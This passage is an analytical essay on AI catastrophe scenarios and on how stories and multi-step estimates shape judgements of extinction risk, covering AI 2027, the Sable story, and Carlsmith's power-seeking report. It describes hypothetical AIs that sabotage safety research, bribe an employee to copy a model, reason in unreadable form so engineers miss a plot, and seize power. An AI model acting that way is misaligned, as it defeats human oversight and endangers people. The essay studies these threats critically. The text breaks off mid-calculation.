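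Yudkowsky and Soares also shaped the plot for their readers. They set it in the near future because that is easier to write. According to *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they also chose an especially slow and comprehensible course of events. They call the result "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They expect the real future to be full of strange details that nobody would believe in a story, just as people in 1925, most of whom had never listened to the radio, would have struggled with an account of social media.

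*AI 2027* is a forecast with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain has almost fully automated coding by early 2027, and China steals its model. The AIs then speed up their own improvement and become superintelligent within about a year. Staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and one of them resigns and leaks a memo to the New York Times. A committee of officials and people from the company votes on whether to slow down, and the story has an ending for each outcome. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, and the AIs gradually take over the economy and kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works.

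Lifland said in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that people often talked about an AI takeover without working out how it would happen. The team wanted a concrete version that others could dispute or build on. They also hoped that a story would reach people who would never finish an abstract argument. Unlike Sable, AI 2027 is a prediction. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that it was one of many possible futures, but the one that seemed most likely to the team.

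In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Critch, a computer scientist, and Tsimerman, a mathematician, tell stories for people who hear that AI might cause extinction and ask "But how?". They explain that someone may privately find such an outcome plausible and still feel odd raising it, so stating it openly makes prevention easier. They sort every omnicide, meaning the killing of all or almost all humans, by who intends to kill, and tell one story for each case. They leave out solutions on purpose, because any solution raises the political question of who should hold the power to prevent a catastrophe. The suggestions in the last column below are therefore not theirs.

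| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | A place to interrupt it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights, jobs and votes; solar panels replace farmland and people starve | Laws that protect food production |
| States | Automated drone forces answer each border violation with a larger attack | A human decision before each escalation |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and tries to bargain with the vaccine | Early limits on private robot forces |
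| Individuals | Groups rehearse an attack on humanity in simulated worlds until it works | Simulation companies that refuse such customers |
| An AI | A social media AI bribes an employee for a copy of a more general AI, and the two win a world war | Security that stops one employee from copying a model |

The five categories cover every case, because a killing is either unintended or intended by a state, another institution, individuals or an AI. The five stories don't cover every case, so a government could prevent all of them and still face a different scenario from one of the same categories.

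### What a story can establish

A scenario can show that an outcome is possible if it contradicts nothing we know and does not skip the difficult steps. Writing the steps in order makes them harder to skip. Pinker considers AI's dependence on chips and electricity a safeguard against an apocalypse, and anyone who writes a year-by-year scenario has to address that dependence. In *AI 2027*, the AIs are superintelligent by the end of 2027 but kill nobody until 2030. Lifland explained that they are in no hurry and wait until robots, power plants and chip factories can keep them running without people.

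The same step appears in Critch and Tsimerman's story about an AI that intends to kill. Its AIs destroy the surviving humans only after building a self-contained economy. If every route to extinction by an AI that wants to survive passes through that step, then control over automated industry is a better safeguard than a defence against any particular weapon. The step's appearance in both stories is only weak evidence that it is necessary, since Critch and Tsimerman had read *AI 2027* and cite it. But there is also a practical reason for it, because machines that still need people to maintain them would not keep running if they killed everyone.

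Other steps are easier to replace. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that governments could make DNA laboratories check that they aren't making anything dangerous, and that people could improve the internet's security. They think these measures would make the world only a little safer, and in the story they stress that Sable has several options at each point. Blocking one option helps less the more alternatives an AI has, and hardly at all if it has ten.

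Changing a story can show which details matter. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 40-minute video version simplified or removed several plot points. The book's pandemic has multiple waves, for example, but the argument works with one. The video also made Sable more like current AIs. In the book, it thinks in raw numbers instead of words. This detail affects the premise that nobody will correct the problem in time, because engineers would find it much harder to notice a plot they cannot read.

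Writing a scenario can also reveal considerations that its writers had missed. Kokotajlo gave two examples in Sun's *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), another podcast interview. An earlier, unpublished scenario made him realise that companies falling behind in the race would have a selfish reason to call for safety rules. And in a war game the team ran while preparing *AI 2027*, players had their AIs invent reliable lie detectors. American and Chinese leaders could then test each other's officials daily to check that nobody was breaking a treaty. The president also used the detectors to test loyalty at home, which led to a coup and a countercoup. The game gives people planning AI treaties a reason to investigate whether such lie detectors are likely, though it doesn't show how likely they are.

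The team also tried for a while to write a happy ending that did not depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but Lifland said they could not come up with anything that seemed realistic. This suggests that a longer slowdown would need unusual international cooperation, at least if China is only a few months behind, as in the story. Failing to think of a story is weaker evidence than finding one, however, because a single coherent story proves that an outcome is possible, while a failure may only reflect the writers' assumptions or lack of imagination.

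### From "might" to "probably"

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, writing about nanotechnology in 2004, examined arguments that we should avoid a technology because it might have a terrible effect, when no reason is given to think the effect likely. He suggests checking such arguments for symmetry by asking whether the opposite effect is just as possible, and whether the same harm might happen even if we avoided the technology.

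The bare claim that AI might kill everyone fails the first check. A superintelligence might also save everyone, for instance by stopping a pandemic that would have wiped us out, so possibility alone is as much a reason to build it as not to. Anyone arguing against building it has to give some reason to think that disaster is more probable than rescue, or that its stakes are higher. Yudkowsky and Soares give such reasons in their five premises, but the story of Sable adds none. Critch and Tsimerman claim only that omnicide is possible, and their stories do support that claim. Benthall's remark that people might invent a deadly virus without AI is an example of the second check.

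Bareis and colleagues quote a related complaint from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann about a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". A writer begins with "if this happened", and a few pages later the reader is preparing for it as though it were coming. Stories make this more likely because the "if" usually appears only once, at the start. Kokotajlo said some readers took *AI 2027* as a statement of what will happen, and Lifland was surprised by how many people fixed on the year in the title. Kokotajlo's own median date for human-level AI was already 2028 when the team published the scenario.

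Detail makes the problem worse, because each added event, like the submarines in *AI 2027*, can lower a story's probability but never raise it (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). Lifland's estimates illustrate this. In the race ending, the AIs adopt power, resources and survival as their final goals, and they kill nearly everyone. He recalled the team giving the first of these a probability of about 10% or 20%. He thinks it less than 50% likely that misaligned AIs in control would kill all humans, since keeping people alive would take so few of their resources, and he said that many of his coauthors were close to 50%. If the two events were independent, the chance of both would be at most about 5% to 10%, even given a takeover by misaligned AIs. Specifying the biological weapon and the date lowers it further. Kokotajlo accepts this, and calls the probability of literally this scenario "extremely small".

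Lifland pointed out that a forecast can be misleading if it always follows the most likely event at each step. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of a very strange event. The most likely outcome in any month is that nothing strange happens, so the forecaster writes a calm story. But the chance of sixty calm months in a row is only 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16%. The calm story is probably wrong, even though it is more probable than any other particular sequence of calm and strange months. The team therefore added some unlikely events on purpose, and Lifland thinks they probably added too few. Critics can fairly call any one of those events far-fetched, but a future with no far-fetched events would be more surprising.

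An ending can be probable even if each story that leads to it is improbable, because many small chances can add up to a large one. The same applies to the scenarios Pinker calls preposterous. Yudkowsky and Soares write that ten or a hundred stories might have been more convincing than one, because they would show how many paths lead to ruin and how narrow the paths to a good future are. But a hundred stories would show only that at least a hundred paths lead to ruin. An optimist could write a hundred stories with happy endings, and comparing the counts wouldn't settle which outcome is more likely, because one likely path can be more probable than a hundred very unlikely ones combined.

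Kokotajlo also wanted more branches, so he ran a contest for other people's scenarios. It drew about fifteen entries, most of which he considered very low quality. Even good entries would have needed probabilities before anyone could combine them into an estimate of risk. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes pairing scenario writers with insurance underwriters to supply those probabilities.

### Scholars who read the texts as narratives

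Several studies examine how people write about AI risk. Bareis and colleagues chose their 81 papers from Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of academic journals. They found 233 items, removed 45 duplicates, and narrowed the rest by reading the abstracts and then the full texts. At least two of the three researchers read each paper, using a common list of questions about its definition of AI, its treatment of time and probability, and its assumptions about society.

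They chose these databases because they expected strict standards there, but still found many bold claims with little support. Many of the papers define AI by its rivalry with humans, and a considerable share link loss of control to consciousness or similar inner states. One paper expects AI to develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Few discuss infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. The criticism of these papers is fair, and it concerns their premises rather than their style. It has less force against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument does not require AI to have feelings.

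In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev compared three manifesto-like texts: *The Problem*, by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms. They asked what future each one describes, who wins and loses, how AI fits into the history of technology, and how much people can still change. MIRI foresees disaster unless the world keeps an "off switch". Andreessen holds that more technology can solve every material problem. DAIR wants technology that serves marginalised communities, and the freedom to refuse systems that harm them.

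Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each narrative treats the course of technology as settled in advance, but their own evidence does not quite support that. They report that DAIR sees AI as something people can reshape or reject. A group that campaigns for a halt must also believe that a halt is possible. And because they chose one text for each camp, they can't say how typical each text is.

In *Unknown Future, Repeated Present* (2022), Micaela Simeone closely reads two opposed philosophers, Nick Bostrom and Luciano Floridi. Floridi dismisses superintelligence as "a mere logical possibility" and wants people to use AI against poverty, injustice and climate change. Bostrom thinks that refusing to estimate its probability only hides our ignorance. Simeone connects their dispute to an old one in geology over whether slow processes or sudden catastrophes shaped the Earth. She also borrows the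 idea of "slow violence", harm so gradual and scattered that it makes a poor story. Her example is biased algorithms, whereas Bostrom's scenario of an AI that seizes the world in a single strike makes a gripping story.

If Simeone is right, people will hear too much about sudden disasters and too little about gradual ones. That is useful to know when choosing which scenarios to study. Critch and Tsimerman's first story, for example, tries to describe a gradual disaster, in which nobody wants to kill anyone and farming slowly disappears. But such a bias would not show whether a sudden disaster is likely. Geologists settled much of their own dispute over gradual and sudden change by examining rocks, where they found evidence of both.

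In *Calamity Theory* (2021), Schuster and Woods criticize the whole field of existential risk on philosophical grounds. Their chapter *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* points out that the field never discusses what "existential" means and ignores the existentialist philosophers, for whom being mortal and dependent on others is part of what it is to exist. Bostrom, by contrast, treats mortality as a problem that a posthuman future should solve. Schuster and Woods think the only sensible way to reduce existential risk is to confront concrete suffering, such as that caused by racism and economic oppression. Their criticism is relevant to Bostrom's early definition of existential risk, which includes a failure to reach technological maturity, but someone who rejects that ideal can still object to everyone being killed.

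### Whether the form matters

Some of these critics infer from a text's form that it is unreliable. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) accepts that science fiction about AI can supply metaphors for thought experiments, but not valid forecasts, because it is drama made for popular consumption. Kokotajlo similarly regards most fiction as dangerous to learn from, since its writers aren't trying to represent reality correctly, but says *AI 2027* differs because its events were the team's best guess. Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, but Kokotajlo says this did not change the events.

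So it matters how a writer chose the events. If an event is in the plot because it is exciting, its inclusion is no evidence that it will happen, though that is no reason to believe it won't. Grba also objects directly to Bostrom that software built for one goal would have no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. This is the right kind of objection because it doesn't depend on how Bostrom wrote. But it doesn't refute Bostrom, who expects an AI to seek power as a means to whatever goal it already has.

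Whether a scenario sounds like fiction is a poor test of whether it could happen. Beard and Torres (2024) reprint, in their history of existential risk research, a complaint by H. G. Wells that if a writer put the "sober probability" of humanity's fall into a tale, every reviewer in London would call it impossible. Simeone repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared that nobody would ever extract useful energy from atoms, and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that an expert's sense of what belongs in fiction can be badly wrong, though Russell chose it because it is striking, and plenty of far-fetched ideas have stayed far-fetched.

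Telling stories about AI takeover might make it more likely, because language models learn from text and a model trained on these stories might learn to behave like the AIs in them. Kokotajlo argued that a company whose AI would turn on people because of a story has deeper problems than the story. He compared the situation to finding raccoons living in the machinery of a moon rocket. It would be sensible to remove them, but also to refuse to board a rocket whose builders let them in. The argument is persuasive about the company's competence, but it also implies that the stories could do some harm.

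Accounts in which AI goes well are stories too, and they need the same scrutiny. Examples include Andreessen's manifesto, the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project's later *AI 2040*. Lifland described the last as a plan in which the American government acts as the authors hope it will. Even "AI will turn out to be an ordinary technology" is a claim about a sequence of events, though people rarely write the sequence down.

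Yudkowsky and Soares invite anyone who is unpersuaded by Sable to write a rival story in similar detail. In their experience, the optimistic stories make AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. That judgment depends on their own premises, so it won't persuade someone who rejects them. The exercise is still useful because it makes an optimist list what has to go right. In the slowdown ending, the committee has to vote for caution, a few months have to be enough to fix the AIs, and the fix has to work even though nobody has had time to test it properly. Lifland agreed that humanity is luckier in that ending than it could reasonably expect to be.

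## Experiments on how stories change judgements of probability

Bareis and colleagues did not test whether drama persuades readers. Psychologists have run such tests since the 1970s, but mostly on subjects other than AI, such as diplomacy, football and cars that won't start. Some of these experiments suggest that people find detailed stories too believable, and others that people give too little weight to what a story leaves out.

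### When detail makes an outcome seem more likely

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Students ranked several statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but the great majority ranked it higher. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Almost nobody made it when told only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman.

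In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tried a similar test on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability of an outcome in 1983, and another estimated the probability that both the outcome and a possible cause would occur. In a separate experiment, 245 students answered questions of this kind. The table gives geometric means, which a few very high answers raise less than they would raise an ordinary average.

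| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and they suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000: 3.1% |

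Each forecaster saw only one version, so none gave contradictory answers. Readers of *AI 2027* are in the same position, because nobody asks them about the outcome on its own before they read the scenario.

The two groups' averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. The invasion may have made a break in relations seem too likely, or the forecasters who saw only the outcome may have failed to think of Poland, making their 0.14% too low. Similarly, someone whose p(doom) rises from 1% to 5% after reading a scenario may have been misled by the details or may have noticed a danger they had overlooked. They are certainly wrong only if they think that exact story is more probable than an AI catastrophe of any kind.

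Causes seem to be especially persuasive. Tversky and Kahneman gave 171 students a sketch of a secretive businessman under police investigation and asked them to rank possible findings by likelihood. When the list included his having killed an employee, 23% ranked this above his being a drug addict. When it included his having killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did, although a killing for one particular reason cannot be more likely than a killing for any reason. In similar problems, adding a motive tended to raise the judged probability when the motive was plausible but not obvious. Scenario writers give many such explanations, such as why the AIs in *AI 2027* wait until 2030 to kill anyone. Readers may take these explanations as a sign that the plot is likely.

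A story may make an event seem more likely even if it doesn't explain the event. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ. Asking students to explain the imagined event as well had no further effect. Imagining a result gave the students no new information, so this is a clearer case of bias than the forecasters' answers. Carter did win, however, so the bias moved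 the students who imagined his victory closer to the correct prediction.

Psychologists disagree about how serious these errors are. Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of them do not violate probability theory, partly because on a strict frequency view the theory does not apply to single events. That would excuse the people who misjudged Linda, but it would also rule out any p(doom). Someone who has already stated a p(doom) therefore can't use this defence. People might instead misunderstand the word "probable". Tversky and Kahneman tested this by offering students $25 if a chosen sequence came up on a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% bet on green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. That was a mistake, because the longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can't be more likely.

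Asking for counts instead of percentages reduces the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure was higher than the first for 65% of the students. The error rate fell to 25% when students estimated the numbers in a sample of 100 men, and to 11% when they also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Someone judging an AI scenario could likewise imagine 100 futures, estimate in how many AI takes control, and then estimate in how many of those it kills everyone. Nobody can check the counts, but they will at least be consistent with each other.

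### What people leave out

Engineers use a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways a system can fail, to estimate the chance of an accident. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three published in 1978, which used a fault tree for a car that won't start. Students estimated how many failures out of every 100 came from each branch, including one for "all other problems". The 93 students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% of failures to that branch.

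Another 29 students saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. The first group had attributed 39% of failures to those three, so the share for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%. It rose to only 14%, even though the students had been warned that the named branches probably did not cover everything. Mechanics with about 15 years' experience did little better, assigning 21.5% to that category when they should have assigned about 44%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car less likely to fail at all. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same bias, found that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still did not adjust fully.

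With superintelligence, the branch for other problems is "some way nobody has thought of". A reader who finds all five of Critch and Tsimerman's stories unlikely will probably give too little weight to what the stories leave out. The mechanics had seen many cars fail and still underestimated the missing branches, and nobody has experience of superintelligence. But people can also overlook routes to safety. Someone who thinks of three ways humanity might survive and finds a flaw in each has not shown that survival is unlikely.

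Tversky and Derek Koehler later explained such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For example, people may think death from "traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" more likely than death from "an accident". In the theory, each description has some amount of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

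P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the different ways A could happen tends to increase its support, and listing the ways B could happen does the same for B.

Suppose a reader gives "AI catastrophe" a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" a support of 9, so their p(doom) is 10%. A book then divides the catastrophe into four kinds, which raises the support for catastrophe to 2. The reader's p(doom) rises to 2/11, or about 18%, although the evidence has not changed. If another book describes ways of avoiding catastrophe and doubles the support for "no catastrophe" to 18, p(doom) returns to 10%. These numbers are invented, and the size of the effect varies. In their 1978 report, *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that extra detail had only small effects on judgements, though people did judge a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches.

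The theory gives no reason to trust the shorter description more, since people may give "an accident" too low a probability because they forget that it includes drowning. It does suggest asking anyone who offers a long list of possible disasters for an equally careful list of ways to avoid them.

### Yudkowsky's own use of this research

Yudkowsky discussed many of these findings long before he and Soares wrote the story of Sable. Yudkowsky (2006), *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a draft of a book chapter that appeared in 2008, cites the Istanbul forecasters to warn that vivid details can make a prediction seem more likely. It also describes a study of business students who were about to fly to Bangkok. On average, one group would pay $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, another $13.90 for the flights in both directions, and a third only $7.44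 for the whole trip, even though that policy covered the most.

He applied the same warning to reassurances. If someone says a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, and the failure of any one of them could kill everyone, each added detail makes the reassurance sound better but also adds another way for it to fail. He noted that people tend to overestimate the chance that seven events, each 90% likely, will all happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of seven events, each 10% likely, will happen. If the events are independent, the probabilities are about 48% and 52%.

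Yudkowsky argued that human extinction in the next century belongs with the second kind of event, because any of several causes would be enough, including one that nobody has foreseen. But the argument in his later book depends on all five of its premises being true, and people tend to overestimate the probability of such combinations. Yudkowsky could reply that survival also requires several things to go right. Both descriptions can be correct, so the probability of disaster can't be settled by describing it as having several sufficient causes or several necessary conditions.

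### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested AI stories directly. The experiments were run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

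The extinction headlines changed people's judgements slightly. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. For the capability rating, participants judged how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so they could give a higher rating without thinking extinction any more probable. Participants in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

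Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether fear of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of the usual standard for significance after correction (P = 0.051). The third experiment had more participants, and each rated more statements. There, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, well within chance. The third result deserves more weight, but a small distraction effect remains possible.

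*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, treated the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich announcement (2025), Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. A few headlines may not have the same effect as years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every risk highly, but a parliament with time for only one AI bill has to choose which risk to address.

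Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea of a "finite pool of worry", in which more concern about one danger leaves less for others. They call superintelligence a charismatic threat because people readily picture it as Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, and they fear that it draws attention away from climate change. They offer no data to support this. Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple version of the argument, in which fear of extinction by AI reduces concern about AI's other harms. But Hoes and Gilardi's ratings cover only AI's risks, so climate change could still lose attention.

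Agar and Vilaça distinguish worry raised by new evidence from worry raised by something like a film. They count ChatGPT's achievements as a reason to worry a bit more about superintelligence. They also say they have not estimated how probable a hostile superintelligence is, and without an estimate they can't show that people worry about it too much. Films may even bring worry closer to the right level. They discuss *The Day After Tomorrow*, which showed a sudden ice age that climate scientists do not take seriously but made people more concerned about a real problem.

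Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and concluded that public concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as damage to jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that people avoid thinking about death and do not see themselves in stories about extinction. They studied how to mobilise the public, not how probable people think extinction is. But if they are right, extinction is a poor subject for campaigners who tell stories about it purely to attract support.

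### Biased listeners and true claims

None of these experiments can show that a claim about AI is false, because people can believe something true for a bad reason. Research by Slovic and colleagues on causes of death illustrates the difficulty. Students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. Their average estimate was 183 for botulism, which actually killed 2, and 1,476 for diabetes, which killed 38,950. In general, they overestimated deaths from dramatic causes and underestimated deaths from undramatic ones that kill one person at a time.

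Two American newspapers carried about three times as many articles about homicide as about deaths from disease, though disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The more deaths from a cause the papers reported, the more common people thought it was, even after the researchers accounted for the actual number of deaths. Slovic and colleagues point out that newspapers may also print what readers already care about, so the influence could run in either direction.

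By this standard extinction by AI is a dramatic danger, and people who have seen the films and headlines may overrate it compared with less dramatic risks. But the researchers needed death statistics to tell that people overestimated botulism, and no such statistics exist for superintelligence. Even knowing the direction of a bias doesn't show that an estimate is too high. People overrated homicide compared with other causes of death, but their average estimate was 5,582 deaths a year, when the true figure was 18,860. Lowering that estimate to correct for sensational news would have made it less accurate.

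## Probabilities assigned premise by premise

Someone who suspects that their p(doom) is biased can look for the mistake more easily if the number has parts. In a premise-by-premise estimate, a person gives each step of an argument a probability, assuming that all the earlier steps are true, and multiplies the results. With three steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

If the separate figures are right, this product is the exact probability that every step is true, whereas Adams's rule gives only a minimum probability for an argument's conclusion. Listing the figures also addresses one complaint about Hubinger's 10%, that nobody could see how he reached it.

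### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, who was then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He asked how likely it is that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070, a year he picked because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see it. The argument concerns what he calls APS systems. These are *advanced* enough to beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. They can also *plan*, and they are *strategically aware*, meaning they understand what gaining power would do for them. They do not have to be superintelligent.

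| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
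| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, drastically reducing the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the first figure on his own and other people's forecasts, and invited readers to substitute their own. His doubt about the second is mainly that collections of specialised programs could do most of the work. On the third, he expects perfect alignment to be very difficult, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and he thinks ordinary testing would expose many faults unless the system was deceiving its makers.

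He expects smaller accidents to give some warning before the trillion-dollar damage of the fourth premise, though he also expects some developers to be reckless and governments to cooperate badly. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but damage on that scale falls far short of ending human control, so he gives the fifth premise only 40%. He says he hasn't thought much about the sixth.

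The total is the probability that people permanently lose control, which could happen without their dying. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that do not fit all six premises. He calls the figure unstable and says it moves between 1% and 10% with his mood. His total ranged from about 1% with low estimates for every premise to about 40% with high ones.

In a note added in May 2022, he said that his estimate had risen above 10%, but not which premises' probabilities had changed. Treating the first two premises as certain and leaving the others unchanged would give just under 10% (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95).

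### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviews, and twelve reviewers who agreed to publish their comments gave probabilities. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Soares, who explained his figure in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest. The median was about 3%, much closer to Carlsmith's estimate.

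The table shows five of the reviewers, including Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027*. Ben Garfinkel researches AI governance, and Christian Tarsney is a philosopher.

| | Possible | Incentives | Alignment hard | Major damage | Loss of power | Catastrophe | Stated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
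| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. His figure for the difficulty of alignment accounts for a factor of 400, his figure for the loss of power for a factor of 80, and everything else for a factor of about seven.

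Garfinkel's and Kokotajlo's estimates show that totals can differ widely even when no single probability is extreme. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, about 108 times Garfinkel's total. Their largest difference is again over the difficulty of alignment, where their estimates differ by a factor of five. They differ by factors of about three on the loss of power and two and a half on the date, and they nearly agree about incentives.

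Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. Their final median for the whole argument was 1%. They rated the first three premises higher than Carlsmith did, at 80%, 90% and 58%, but the other three lower. They gave 25% for the trillion dollars of damage, 5% for a permanent loss of power after that, and 40% for the last premise. The last premise is partly a judgement about whether a future run by AIs would be bad, which a record of accurate forecasts cannot settle.

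### From useful power to sought power

Thorstad, whose figures are very low, objects to the middle of the argument. Carlsmith's case, like Bostrom's, relies on instrumental convergence. Thorstad distinguishes two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that more power would help an agent achieve its goals, which is nearly trivial, because it is true of toddlers and toads. The second is that the agent will actually try to take power from humanity, which doesn't follow from the first. Some researchers have tried to connect the two claims with mathematical theorems about power-seeking. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to this approach.

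The distinction is sound, and it resembles Grace's remark that taking over the universe would help a little with finding romance. Carlsmith's third and fourth premises require systems that actually seek power, so he needs to explain why they would seek it as well as why it would be useful to them. His reasons for expecting them to seek it, such as the difficulty of controlling what a trained system ends up pursuing, are not conclusive, and he gives the third premise a probability of only 40%.

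Thorstad's objection is a good reason for going below 40%, but it is hard to see how it justifies 0.1%. A missing argument leaves a premise unsupported, while 0.1% means being 99.9% sure that the premise is false. Very small totals are also sensitive to slight doubts about the figures behind them. If Thorstad allowed a 1% chance that Carlsmith's figures were right, that alone would contribute 0.05%, more than 2,000 times his stated total. A similar allowance would hardly change Soares's 77%.

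### Does splitting an argument lower the answer?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave each a 50% chance, which makes about 2% overall. Yudkowsky took up the example when Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky allowed that a low initial estimate might have been reasonable, but he objected to the method, which he named the multiple-stage fallacy.

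In his account, it usually combines three mistakes. People give each stage the probability it seems to have today, when they should imagine a world in which all the earlier stages have happened. They forget other possible ways to reach the outcome. They also prefer moderate probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by adding stages.

Soares suspects that Carlsmith's 5% arose in this way. If people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give every step about 50%, six steps produce 1.6% and three produce 12.5%, whatever the subject. Soares himself reached 77% with a three-step version of the argument and 69% with the six steps, although he had learned nothing in between. Carlsmith's three-step and six-step versions both come to about 5%, but he deliberately made them agree.

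A simple example shows how large the first of Yudkowsky's mistakes can be. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, and a disaster needs five steps. In the dangerous world, where alignment is hard and governments are incompetent, each step has a 90% chance of happening, independently of the others. In the safe world each has a 30% chance. Before anything has happened, every step has a probability of 60%, the average of the two. Multiplying these averages gives

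0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078

But the world is either dangerous or safe for all five steps, so the true probability is

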